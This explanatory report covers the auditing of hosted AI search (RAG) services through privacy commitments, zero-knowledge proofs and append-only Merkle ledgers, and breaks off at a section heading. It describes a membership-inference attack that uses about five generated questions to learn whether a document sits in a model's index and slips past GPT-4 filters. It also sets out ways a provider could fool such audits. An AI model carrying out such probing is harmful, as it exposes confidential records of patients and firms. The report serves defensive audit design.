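# Auditing hosted AI services with public commitments and an append-only ledger of queries

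## What is being audited, and what must a reader know first?

Many organisations rent an AI search service. They upload their documents, their staff type questions, and a language model on the vendor's computers writes answers from what the search finds. Researchers have designed versions of these services with a mathematical promise that the search results reveal only a limited amount about any single document, whatever a user asks. An audit has to establish that the vendor ran the search in the way that makes this promise true, without exposing the documents. In one cryptographic approach, the vendor publishes short fingerprints of its model, search index and privacy settings before a fixed period begins. It then enters every query from that period, with a proof attached, in a record that nobody can alter without being detected. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*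 (Burnat, 2026) gives the fullest protocol of this kind.

Take a hypothetical firm of four hundred people. It has put contracts, board papers and personnel memos into one shared index, and all its staff can question that index through a hosted service. They see answers, not files. The service promises each account a privacy limit, so that a month of questions should tell an employee very little about whether one particular memo is in there. (Burnat lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI Assistants among the services with this general architecture, but does not say that they advertise such a limit.)

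The staff cannot check the promise, because the limit works through random noise inside the search, and an answer written after a noisy search looks much like one written after an exact search. Outsiders see even less. A staged test would not settle the matter either, because a provider could switch the noise on only for accounts it believes are the auditor's. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite the precedent of Volkswagen's diesel engines, which recognised the laboratory emissions test and behaved differently on the road.

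Giving an auditor the documents and the query log would expose the documents that the limit protects, and the queries are almost as sensitive. For example, an employee's search for redundancy terms at the Leeds office would reveal a good deal to anyone reading the log. Scaramuzza and colleagues add that such disclosure often breaches contracts and data-protection law. Even with a copy of an index, an auditor would still have to take the provider's word that this index answered the questions. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) make the same point about rules in *Accountable Algorithms*, where they argue that however openly an authority publishes its rule, people can still wonder whether it applied that rule to them.

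### How the search works

Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It starts with an embedder, a model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The embedder in Burnat's largest test produces 384 numbers per passage. The index stores these vectors for all of a customer's documents.

Suppose instead that a vector had only two numbers and the firm's index held three documents. The question "Are there job cuts planned in Leeds?" becomes (0.6, 0.8). The redundancy memo has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the canteen menu (1, 0) and the parking rules (−0.8, 0.6). The service scores each document's similarity to the question by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the products, which gives 0.96 for the memo, 0.60 for the menu and 0 for the parking rules. It then keeps the K documents with the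 highest scores, the "top K". With K = 1, it keeps only the memo. The service pastes the memo's text into a prompt next to the question, and a language model, the generator, writes the reply.

One embedder and one generator usually serve many customers. Burnat calls each customer organisation a tenant and gives it its own index. An account is one user login that belongs to a tenant, and a search from an account touches only that tenant's index. Unless access control fails, a stranger therefore learns nothing about the firm's memos from the search, so the person to worry about is someone with a valid login.

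### Working out whether a document is in the index

The basic attack is membership inference, which means determining whether the index contains a given document. The name comes from older attacks on training data, which tried to determine whether a model had learned from a certain record. As the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, RAG has moved the target to the document store, because a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when the store holds the relevant text. An attacker can measure that difference to infer whether a document is in the store.

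The attacker already has the document, but its presence in the index may be secret. For example, a patient's record in a clinic's index shows that the clinic treats the patient, and a rival's draft contract in a firm's index shows that the firm has seen the draft.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the attack that needs only five questions per document. A program reads the candidate document and writes broad, natural-sounding questions that the document would answer. It sends these to the service, splits each reply into single claims, and uses a second model to test whether the claims follow logically from the document. Replies of "I don't know" count against membership. On three public collections of scientific and medical text, the attack reached an AUC of up to 0.991. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random document from the index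 above a random document from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. An earlier method needed about thirty questions and reached 0.915. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught about 6% of the attack's questions, and another filter that caught more of them also flagged as many as 88% of innocent questions.

Nguyen and colleagues attack the final answer, including the generator's contribution, and their method still worked against defences that add noise to the generated text. Burnat's protocol adds noise to the similarity scores instead. Its guarantee covers only the search step, not what the generated answer reveals about the retrieved documents.

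### The privacy limit, exactly

The limit itself comes from differential privacy, a definition that compares two possible worlds. Let D be an index and D′ a neighbouring index that differs from it in one document. Let M be the randomised search, and S any set of possible results. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

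The inequality means that no single document can raise the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. It also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so the same limit applies to how much a document can lower a probability.

In the three-document index, the first slot can hold either the redundancy memo or a harmless notice. If the first slot comes out on top in 10% of searches with the notice, the memo can raise that to at most 27.2% when ε = 1 and δ = one in a million (own working). At ε = 5 the permitted factor is 148, and the ceiling rises to about 99.4% (own working). The only remaining limit is that the share of searches in which the first slot loses, 90% with the notice, cannot shrink by more than that factor. ε also limits an attacker's success rate. Burnat uses a standard result that converts ε into a ceiling on membership inference. At ε = 1,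 an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly at most about 73% of the time, whatever the method (own working, ignoring δ).

The usual way to meet the definition is the Gaussian mechanism. The provider adds to each similarity score a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

a formula that holds for ε below 1. Here Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that a change of one document can move a score. Burnat sets it to 1. That looks too low for the general case, since the score between two vectors of length one can run from −1 to 1, and a swapped document could therefore move it by 2, which would call for twice the noise (own working).

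Even at Δ = 1, the noise is heavy. For ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, σ is about 10.6, while the memo in the example beats the canteen menu by only 0.36. With that much noise, the memo would rank first in about 35% of searches, compared with 33% by chance (own working). These figures are for a single query. An account that makes many queries has to divide its privacy budget among them, so each one needs even more noise.

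A customer who reads "ε = 1" in a contract learns little from it. NIST, the US standards institute, has said that a lack of standards hampers the use of differential privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, can help a customer interpret the number, but it cannot show that the provider added the noise.

### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

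For that the auditor needs three tools, each of which builds on the one before.

A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length. Burnat's protocol uses SHA-256, which gives 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is a word or an entire model. The output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same value, but nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. So a provider that publishes the hash of its embedder today cannot produce a different embedder next month and pass it off as the original.

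Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope. It is binding if the committer cannot later open it to show anything but the original contents, and hiding if an outsider can learn nothing about the contents from the sealed envelope. A bare hash is binding but not always hiding. If a provider commits to the secret number 10 by publishing its hash, a reader can hash every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which output matches. If the provider instead hashes the number together with a long random string that it keeps secret, the reader would also have to guess the string, which is infeasible. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) writes this as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is the randomness. To open the commitment, the provider reveals both m and ρ.

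But a provider with confidential contents wants to avoid opening the envelope, so it needs a third tool, the zero-knowledge proof. This convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. In the classic classroom example, a colour-blind man holds two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. A friend claims that the colours differ. The man puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees two colours is right every time. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and the chance of twenty correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. The test is therefore sound, meaning that a false claim almost never passes. It is also zero-knowledge, because the man never learns which ball is red.

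The formal version has a public statement and private evidence for it, called the witness. Luck and colleagues list three things an audit needs from such a proof system: an honest prover always succeeds, a prover who succeeds must have a valid witness, and the exchange reveals nothing except that the witness exists. A back-and-forth like the one with the two balls would be useless for thousands of queries, so modern systems do without it. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe how the prover rewrites the whole computation as additions and multiplications, and how a hash function can supply the random challenges that would otherwise come from the doubter. The result is a file that anyone can check later. In Burnat's audit, the public statement consists of the commitments and the query's ledger entry, while the witness includes the document vectors and the source of the noise.

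### Commit first, prove later

The idea of publishing commitments in advance and proving compliance afterwards predates RAG. Kroll and colleagues proposed it for automated decisions by governments and companies, such as choosing whom to audit for tax. The decision-maker commits to its decision rule before it decides anything. For each case, it then commits to the input and outcome and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed input, yields the committed outcome.

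Kroll and colleagues use the US diversity visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 visas a year, as their worked example. Some applicants suspect that the government rigs it, and programming errors did initially produce wrong results in the lottery for fiscal year 2012. Publishing everything would reveal who applied, which many applicants do not want. Outsiders still could not re-run the lottery, because the software drew its random numbers from the operating system and gave a different result each time. Kroll and colleagues would instead have the State Department publish commitments to its software and to all the applications, fix the random seed by a procedure that outsiders trust, and prove that the winners follow from these. They concede in a footnote that it is much harder to prove that the list of entries matches the people who really applied, with no invented names. A ledger of queries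 has a similar problem, since even a perfect proof about every entry cannot by itself show that every query has an entry.

An audit scheme has to protect an honest provider from false accusations as well as customers from a dishonest provider. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) reports that later analysis of Kroll's original protocol found a flaw that let anyone subject to a decision falsely accuse the authority of misconduct.

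Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a company proves in zero knowledge that its hidden model is accurate on a set of test data. They show that a company that sees the test data before committing to a model can doctor its training data to pass the audit. One of their models passed an audit with valid proofs and more than 99% accuracy, then scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Burnat's protocol therefore requires all commitments before the audited period begins, and *V3DB* (2026) likewise ties proofs of correct vector search to a database snapshot that the operator has publicly committed to.

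### The protocol in outline

Burnat's protocol has three parties. The provider runs the service and knows the index, the model and the secret randomness. The auditor, whom Burnat calls the verifier, might be a regulator or a customer's representative, and has no prior reason to trust the provider. The observer is anyone who reads the public ledger.

The audit has four phases and covers a fixed period called the audit window. Before the window opens, the provider publishes commitments to its embedder and prompt template, every tenant's document vectors, a random seed that will generate the noise, and a policy. The policy states the privacy budget per account and a cap, which is the largest number of cooperating accounts the guarantee covers. During the window, the provider attests each query with a zero-knowledge proof that the search used the committed embedder and index, took its noise from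 the committed seed, added that noise before choosing the top K, and stayed within the right tenant's documents. It then appends a record to the ledger and gives the account a signed receipt. After the window closes, the provider estimates from the ledger how many accounts seem to have worked together, and proves that it applied the agreed method. Finally, the auditor verifies the commitments, the proofs (all of them or a random sample), the ledger and any receipts that customers send in, and checks that the estimate stays under the declared cap. The verdict is either a fail or a pass with a figure called ε_audit. This figure is larger than the limit for one account whenever the cap is above one, because accounts that pool their answers learn more together than any of them does alone.

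The audit checks "order" in two unrelated senses. The ledger fixes the order of records. It is a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes topped by a single short value that depends on every entry below, so if a provider removed or rearranged old entries, the ledger would no longer match the values already published. The zero-knowledge proofs fix the order of steps inside each search. Noise can change which document a search returns only if the provider adds it before choosing the document. In the small index, if the provider first picks the memo for its top score of 0.96 and then adds noise to that score, the search still returns the memo. A provider could keep an intact ledger of searches that all added the noise too late, or run every search correctly and leave half of them out of the ledger.

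Burnat names no company that runs such a query ledger. The paper's attacks ran only on a local test program, and its proving times come from a cost model rather than a working deployment. Current record-keeping falls far short of such a ledger. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes organisations that cannot easily work out which version of a model was live on a given day, because the evidence is scattered across configuration files, developers' logs and email threads. It also proposes a tamper-evident ledger and connects it to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers automatic logging by high-risk systems. That ledger records training runs, approvals and deployments, but not what each customer asked.

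## What does the provider commit to before the audit begins?

Before the audit window opens, the provider in Burnat's protocol publishes short values that fix everything the later proofs refer to. Four values cover the whole service, and each tenant adds one more, so a service with a hundred tenants publishes 104 values, which take up about two printed pages. In the formulas below, H is the hash function SHA-256 and ‖ means joining items end to end.

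### The embedder and the documents

The first value covers the software that turns text into vectors:

C_emb = H(embedder ‖ prompt template ‖ tokenizer ‖ schema)

The tokenizer cuts text into the units that the embedder reads. The schema records how many documents each tenant has and where each tenant's documents begin and end. Once C_emb is public, the provider cannot switch to a cheaper embedder unnoticed, because every proof has to show that the committed embedder produced the question's vector. The guarantee ends at the search step, and the formula does not include the generator, so a provider could replace the language model that writes the answers and still pass.

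Each tenant's documents get a commitment of their own:

C_t = VCom(the vectors of all of tenant t's documents)

VCom is a vector commitment, which fixes a whole list but lets the provider later prove the entry at one position without revealing the rest. Burnat suggests a Merkle tree, in which the provider hashes each vector, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. To prove one entry out of 100,000, the provider supplies about 17 hashes (own working). Without C_t, a provider could search the real documents with no noise, then invent a second set of vectors for which a noisy search gives the same answer, and prove that search instead. Customers of hosted search face a version of this problem even where nobody has promised them privacy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERIF* that these customers cannot verify that results come from the promised index,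 parameters and snapshot.

Committing to the vectors is enough if the service scores every document for every question. Many large services instead follow links between similar documents and score only the ones they reach. In *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), the provider also commits to the links, because the same documents with different links can give different results. Burnat's formula does not include links, although one of Burnat's experiments uses this kind of search.

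### The noise, the ledger and the policy

The noise comes from a secret random string s, at least 256 bits long and fresh for each window:

C_seed = H(s)

If the provider could choose s after seeing a question, it could try strings until the noise ranked its preferred document first. In the three-document index, at the noise level worked out earlier, this would take about three tries for a single question (own working). Publishing a commitment to s before the audit begins prevents this, though the provider still chooses s. The provider never opens this commitment, even to the auditor, who could otherwise subtract the noise from the scores.

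The ledger starts empty, and its first value is the hash of an empty symbol:

C_ledger,0 = H(⊥)

Anyone can compute this value in advance. It stops the provider from starting the window with a ledger that already contains records.

The last value covers the privacy terms:

C_policy = H(ε_acc ‖ δ_acc ‖ σ ‖ k_max ‖ δ_policy ‖ W)

Here ε_acc and δ_acc are the limits for one account, σ is the noise scale, k_max is the coalition cap, δ_policy is the δ promised against a whole coalition, and W is the audit window. A provider that promised ε_acc = 1 but secretly ran the month at 4 because the results were poor cannot claim afterwards that 4 was the policy. It also cannot raise the cap from 10 to 50 after the ledger shows 30 accounts working together, or decide in April that the audit covered only two low-traffic weeks in March.

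If the provider joined the numbers by writing them one after another, σ = 10 with k_max = 15 and σ = 101 with k_max = 5 would both contribute "1015", and the two policies would have the same hash. Fixed-length fields prevent this.

A more serious gap is that the hash omits the rate limit in Burnat's policy, which is the number of questions an account may ask per window. The amount of noise needed depends on this limit. For ε_acc = 1 and δ_acc = one in a million, Burnat's calibration gives a σ of about 3,600 for a limit of 10,000 questions and about 1,700 for a limit of 2,500 (own working). A provider that commits to the smaller σ and then lets accounts ask 10,000 questions delivers roughly ε = 2 instead of 1, because ε grows with the square root of the number of questions. An auditor could count each account's questions, since ledger records name the account, but Burnat's list of checks doesn't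 include this. The hash formula also omits the settings of the method that looks for cooperating accounts, although the paper's text describes them as bound by C_policy.

### Why δ_policy must exceed k_max · δ_acc

δ_acc is the small allowance in one account's guarantee. When accounts pool their answers, the allowances add up. With δ_acc at one in a million and a cap of 50 accounts, they come to 50 in a million, so a provider that promised the whole coalition one in a million would be promising more than the proof supports. Burnat presents the rule as a correction to naive accounting that overlooks this sum.

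δ_policy has to be strictly larger because the theorem for combining many queries needs an allowance of its own:

δ_comp = δ_policy − k_max · δ_acc

The final ε contains the term log(1/δ_comp), which grows without limit as δ_comp approaches zero. A provider can lower the ε on its certificate by declaring a larger δ_policy, so a customer should read the two numbers together. At δ = 0.001, a service with a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing every document in full would satisfy the definition (own working). With δ_acc at one in a million, the rule pushes δ_policy above 0.001 once the cap reaches 1,000 accounts.

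Burnat writes that C_policy enforces the rule, but a hash only fixes the numbers and doesn't check whether they follow it. To check that, the auditor has to read the policy and do the multiplication.

### Proving the date

All of this depends on the provider having published every value before the window opened, so the auditor checks that first. Burnat does not specify how to establish it. A date on the provider's own website proves little, since the provider can edit the page.

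An outsider needs a dated record that the provider does not control. The provider can hash all 104 strings together and publish the single result in a newspaper, on a public blockchain, or in the log of a timestamping service that signs each hash with its arrival time. The timestamping company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times* in the 1990s. Anyone with the old newspaper and the provider's strings can recompute the hash and compare it with the printed one.

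Even with a reliable date, a provider could publish twenty packages before the window, each with a different seed or policy, and show the auditor whichever one suits it at the end. The provider and auditor therefore have to agree beforehand on one place to publish and one package per window. Other protocols mostly treat this problem as solved. Avramov and colleagues assume that the provider publishes its commitment before the first query and that clients can learn it, while *V3DB* leaves the choice of the current commitment to signed bulletins or transparency logs.

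### When the documents change

Burnat fixes the embedder for the whole window and commits to the document vectors at the start, but gives no procedure for updates, even though few organisations go a month without changing their documents.

The simplest policy is to freeze the index during each window. With monthly windows, a new document becomes searchable after fifteen days on average, and a personnel memo indexed by mistake stays searchable until the window closes. But the guarantee holds exactly as stated, because the definition compares two fixed indexes.

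Shorter windows would cut the wait, but Burnat gives each account a fresh privacy budget whenever a window opens. If an account uses its full budget of ε = 1 every day for thirty days, its ε for the month is about 5.5 for any document that was there throughout (own calculation, using the square root of 30 and ignoring smaller terms). To keep the monthly ε at 1, the provider would have to set the daily ε at about 0.18.

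The alternative is to publish a new commitment for every version of the index, as V3DB does. The auditor must then check that each proof refers to the version in force when the query was answered, or the provider could answer from an outdated index. Burnat's ledger records have a timestamp written by the provider but no version field, so the format would need one. C_emb would also need to change, because its schema includes document counts, so an upload by one tenant changes a value that every tenant's proofs rely on. The extra computation is small, since replacing one vector in a tree of 100,000 means recomputing about 17 hashes. However, observers can see from each new commitment that the index has changed.

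The privacy guarantee still holds when documents are revised, but it now compares two histories of the index that are identical except for one document and its later revisions, rather than two fixed indexes (own working). If every revision replaces the previous one, the search for each question still covers at most one affected entry, and the noise is sufficient. If the old version stays searchable alongside the new one, a search can cover two affected entries, and ε for that document rises by about 40%.

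### Binding commitments to bad data

A provider can commit to a bad index or model and keep to it faithfully. Avramov and colleagues explicitly leave this problem aside. They prove that a result follows from the committed index, but not that the index is well formed. Burnat lists a similar limit for the protocol, which does not show that the embedder resists attacks that reconstruct text from vectors.

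In a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Luck and colleagues show how far a provider can exploit this. Their running example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims and must prove that its hidden model is more than 95% accurate. The auditor reveals a test set, the insurer then commits to a model, and a zero-knowledge proof shows how the model scores.

The insurer builds its training data from every test case, labelled with the correct answer, and adds near-copies of each one that differ slightly in a single feature, all labelled "deny". For 1,000 test cases with ten features each, that makes 20,000 near-copies. It then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of threshold questions, until all the cases at the end of each branch have the same label. Luck and colleagues prove that the resulting tree approves a claim only if it lies within a tiny distance of a test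 case, so the model gets every test case right but denies almost everyone else. Requiring a proof of correct training would not help, because the insurer did train the model correctly.

The experiments on six public datasets used a stronger version of the attack that also reverses the labels in the ordinary training data, which produced the drop from 99% to below 30% mentioned earlier. A related attack on fairness audits produced models that showed almost no gap between the sexes on the test set and almost the largest possible gap in use. Neural networks were harder to manipulate. On one employment dataset, a network averaged 89% on the audit cases and 70% on fresh ones, and the paper calls its evidence for such models preliminary.

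An auditor cannot reliably catch the forgery by comparing the training data with the test set, because the provider can add extra copies of the test set until the averages match as closely as it likes. In the published comparison, the forged data resembled the test set more closely than honest data did.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of the six, the provider itself supplies the data the certificate is based on. The other three vulnerable schemes allow public test sets, which a provider can study before it commits.

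Their remedy is to have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases at random. The provider proves its score only after the draw. A standard bound determines the sample size. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and draws 10,000 cases, it accepts the model when at most 7% of the answers are wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% then passes less than once in a thousand audits. With 40,000 cases, the margin on each side of the cutoff falls from two percentage points to one. The drawback is that the auditor needs new cases for every audit, because the provider usually sees them.

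### Does the attack work on an audit of queries?

The insurer's method fails against Burnat's audit when the auditor checks every record, because the auditor is checking the computation behind each real question and there is no test set to study. The survey by Luck and colleagues supports this, since one of the schemes that resisted, FairProof, issues a separate certificate for each customer's query. If the auditor checks only a sample of records, it must draw the sample after the ledger closes. A provider that knew the sample in advance could process those queries properly and leave out the noise everywhere else.

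Another attack in the same paper does apply here, and it needs no test data. It targets a certificate that a company trained a model with differential privacy. The company adds copies of the records whose privacy it wants to weaken, then trains as the rules prescribe. Because the noise is scaled to hide a single record, it gives less protection to a record that appears several times.

A search index has the same weakness. If nine entries hold the same memo, removing the memo changes nine scores, so its true ε is about three times the declared one (this report's calculation, using the square root of nine for Gaussian noise), yet every proof would still be valid. This can happen without any cheating if staff saved the memo in nine folders, or if the service splits a long memo into passages and stores each as an entry.

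A dishonest provider has an easier way to cheat. Burnat's noise assumes that every vector has length one, and none of the listed proofs checks this. Suppose the provider commits to an embedder that multiplies its output by ten. Question and document vectors both grow tenfold, so the scores grow a hundredfold and the noise is a hundred times too small. In the three-document index, the scores become 96, 60 and 0. With noise set for ε = 0.5, the memo came first in about 35% of searches before the change, and now comes first in about 99% (own working). The provider has a commercial reason to do this, because customers get accurate search and the auditor sees only valid proofs.

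Requiring the provider to prove that every committed document vector, and the vector of each question, has length one would fix the length problem. Duplicates are harder to prevent. For training data, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record so that the company cannot duplicate it, but they leave the design to future work. In a hosted search service, the tenant could sign a list of its documents and the provider could prove that the index contains each one once. Long documents would still take up several entries, so the provider would have to state in the policy how many entries one document may fill and scale the noise to match. A limit of twenty passages would require about four and a half times as much noise (own working).

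## How does the ledger record queries and fix their order?

The commitments fix what the provider may search and how much noise it must add. To document what it then does, the provider in Burnat's protocol adds one record to the ledger for every query in the window. A record has six fields, filled in here for the earlier question about job cuts:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Account | login 217 |
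| Tenant | the firm of four hundred people |
| Hash of the query | SHA-256 of "Are there job cuts planned in Leeds?" |
| Hash of the top K | SHA-256 of the search result, here the redundancy memo |
| Timestamp | 3 March, 09:14:07 |
| Proof | the zero-knowledge proof that the search followed the commitments |

The ledger does not contain the text of the question or the result. Someone who already knows the question can hash it and check that the record matches. The account does not sign the record, so a provider could enter questions that nobody asked. Burnat's checks would not expose these invented questions, because the provider can process one correctly and attach a valid proof.

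### Building the tree

Burnat leaves building the tree to a companion software toolkit. The example below follows *RFC 9162*, a 2021 specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates.

Suppose the ledger holds eight records. The provider puts a byte with the value 0 in front of each record and hashes it:

a1 = H(00 ‖ record 1), and so on up to a8 = H(00 ‖ record 8)

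It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, puts a byte with the value 1 in front, and hashes again:

b12 = H(01 ‖ a1 ‖ a2), and likewise b34, b56 and b78

Two more rounds of the same step give c1234 and c5678, and finally the root, R8 = H(01 ‖ c1234 ‖ c5678).

```
                      R8
              /                \
         c1234                  c5678
        /     \                /     \
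     b12       b34          b56       b78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   a1   a2   a3   a4      a5   a6   a7   a8
```

If the provider changes one character of record 2, then a2 changes, and so do b12, c1234 and R8. Swapping records 2 and 3 also changes the root, because b12 would then combine a1 with a3.

The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off an inner node as a record. Without them, a record containing the string a5 ‖ a6 would hash to b56, the hash of the inner node above records 5 and 6. The provider could then present R8 as the root of a smaller tree, with one meaningless record in place of those two. With the 00 prefix, that record hashes to H(00 ‖ a5 ‖ a6), which differs from b56.

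### Proving that a record is in the ledger

An auditor who has R8 and record 6 can check that the record belongs under that root without fetching the other seven. The provider sends three hashes, a5, b78 and c1234, and the auditor works upwards:

1. a6 = H(00 ‖ record 6)
2. b56 = H(01 ‖ a5 ‖ a6)
3. c5678 = H(01 ‖ b56 ‖ b78)
4. R8 = H(01 ‖ c1234 ‖ c5678)

If the last value equals the published root, record 6 is in the tree. To fake this inclusion proof for an altered record, the provider would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value.

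The calculation also confirms the record's position. Counting from zero, record 6 is number 5, which is 101 in binary. The auditor reads those digits from right to left, putting the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. So a5 goes on the left in step 2, b78 on the right in step 3, and c1234 on the left in step 4. If the provider claimed a different position, the auditor would join the hashes in a different order and get the wrong root.

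Each doubling of the ledger adds one hash to the proof, so a ledger with a billion records needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Older tamper-evident logs used a chain, in which every record contains the hash of the one before it. Checking an old record in a chain means working through every record after it. Crosby and Wallach replaced the chain with a tree in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For a log of 80 million events, they compare an 800 MB trace from a chain with a 3 KB proof from their prototype.

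The 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so the tree is unlikely to slow down a query ledger. In Burnat's cost model, one zero-knowledge proof takes about nine seconds for an index of 100,000 documents, enough time for the prototype to log some 15,000 events (own calculation).

### Proving that the provider kept the old records

An inclusion proof covers only one root, so it doesn't stop the provider from publishing a root on Monday, rewriting an old record, and publishing a root for the rewritten ledger on Tuesday. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that the later tree begins with all the records of the earlier one, in the same order.

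Suppose the auditor saved the root when the ledger had six records. The first four go on the left of the tree and the other two on the right, so R6 = H(01 ‖ c1234 ‖ b56). Later the provider publishes R8 and sends three hashes: c1234, b56 and b78. The auditor combines c1234 with b56 and gets R6. It then combines b56 with b78 to get c5678, and c1234 with c5678 to get R8. The same c1234 and b56 lead to both roots, so the first six records are the same in both trees. If the provider had changed record 2 in between, no single value of c1234 would produce both roots.

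A consistency proof for a billion records has at most 31 hashes and contains none of the records' data. Canciani, Felicioli and colleagues (2023) recommend such proofs in *Auditable data structures* because an outside auditor can use them to check the history of a confidential log without knowing what is in it.

In Burnat's list of checks, the auditor verifies that the final ledger is a valid extension of the starting ledger. This proves nothing, because the starting ledger is empty and every list of records extends an empty list. Laurie and colleagues define consistency proofs only when the earlier tree has at least one record. A provider could rewrite the entire ledger on the last day of the window and still pass this check, and only a customer's receipt could contradict the new version.

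The auditor therefore needs roots saved during the window. If it downloads every record, it can rebuild the tree one record at a time and compare each root with the one the provider published at that point. If it checks only a sample, it should ask for a consistency proof between each saved root and the next.

### What a position reveals about time

The provider in Burnat's protocol publishes a new root after adding each record. Nobody can compute a root before the records under it exist, so if an outsider saved the sixth root, R6, at noon on Tuesday, records 1 to 6 existed by then. Records 7 and 8 entered the ledger later, but they may describe older queries, because the provider can hold records back. An honest provider can also record queries out of order. Each record includes a proof that the provider has to finish first, so when two servers work in parallel, the query that arrived first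 can end up second in the ledger.

The order of records between two saved roots has to be taken on trust from the provider. If someone independent saves every root, each gap contains a single record, so the provider can't reorder anything. If the saved roots are a day apart, the provider can rearrange that day's records before it computes the next root to be saved. Certificate logs allow some disorder of this kind. Laurie and colleagues don't require entries to be in strict chronological order, only that a log add each accepted certificate within a maximum delay it has declared.

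The timestamp cannot prove the true time either, because the provider writes it. An auditor could at least check that timestamps never decrease from one ledger entry to the next, but Burnat's list does not include this check.

A worse problem is that the timestamp lets the provider choose the noise. Burnat derives the noise for each query from the committed seed, the account, the tenant, the query's hash and the timestamp. The provider cannot change the seed, but once it has the question, it can try timestamps until one produces noise that puts its preferred document first. This is no harder than trying new seeds, so committing to the seed prevents much less than it seems to. A large index needs many more tries than the three-document one, but microsecond timestamps would offer a million candidates for every second of clock time.

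The proof would still be valid if the provider chose the timestamp to get the noise it wanted, since it did use the committed seed and the recorded timestamp. Deriving the noise from the record's position in the ledger instead would not help much, because the provider could insert invented queries until it reached a position that gave the noise it wanted. A better fix is for the customer's software to send a random number with each query and for the provider to be required to include that number in the record and in the noise calculation.

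### Different ledgers for different people

So far, we have assumed that everyone holds the same roots. Suppose the provider answered 200 of the month's 10,000 queries without noise and keeps two ledgers to hide this. Staff who look up their own queries get inclusion proofs from the true ledger. The auditor gets a second ledger, in which 200 invented, correctly processed queries replace the bad ones. Both ledgers are proper, append-only Merkle trees, and every proof within each is valid. This is called a split view, and nobody can detect it by examining only one ledger.

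Burnat calls the ledger public but doesn't say where it is published or how readers could confirm that they all see the same roots. In this example, receipts from the other 9,800 queries would not expose the fraud, because the auditor checks only that each receipt's record is in the final ledger at the stated position. But every receipt also contains the root at the time of the query, signed by the provider. If the auditor asked for a consistency proof from that root to the final one, any receipt issued after the first swapped record would reveal the swap. The proof would add about a kilobyte per receipt.

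A more general remedy is to publish the roots where the provider cannot show different versions to different readers. *TAP* (Reijsbergen, Maw and colleagues, 2022) is a design for data services whose customers can verify the results. The server posts its roots to an unalterable bulletin board, such as a public blockchain. *TAP* assumes that the board is trustworthy.

In *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement for stored files on a local copy of the Ethereum blockchain. Storing one root used 91,863 units of gas, which Ethereum uses to calculate fees. A provider that posted a root after each of a million queries would pay a million fees, whereas one that posted hourly would pay 720 in thirty days (own working). However, hourly roots fix the order of records only from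 one hour to the next.

Readers can also compare roots with each other, a practice called gossip. Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass each new root to auditors immediately, and assume at least one auditor is incorruptible. The auditors then demand consistency proofs between the roots they have collected. If a provider keeps two ledgers, it cannot supply a proof connecting a root of one to a root of the other after the ledgers diverge.

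Gossip, in which users compare the roots they receive, is poorly suited to a query ledger because it compromises privacy. Laurie and colleagues forbid certificate logs from signing new roots more often than a declared rate, because a log that gave every visitor a different root could recognise a visitor when that root turned up again. In Burnat's protocol, every query has its own root, and the matching record names the account. An employee who shares a root from a receipt therefore reveals which account made the query and when.

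Witnesses avoid this problem. A witness is an independent organisation that co-signs roots. It needs to keep only the last root it signed for each ledger. When the provider sends a new root with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof before signing the root. It never sees records or deals with customers. The auditor accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures needed depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are five witnesses and four must sign, any two accepted roots share at least three signers. An honest witness never signs two conflicting roots, so a split view would need three dishonest witnesses. If only three had to sign, one dishonest witness could be enough (own working). But when four must sign, the provider cannot get a root accepted while two witnesses are offline.

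### What certificate logs have taught

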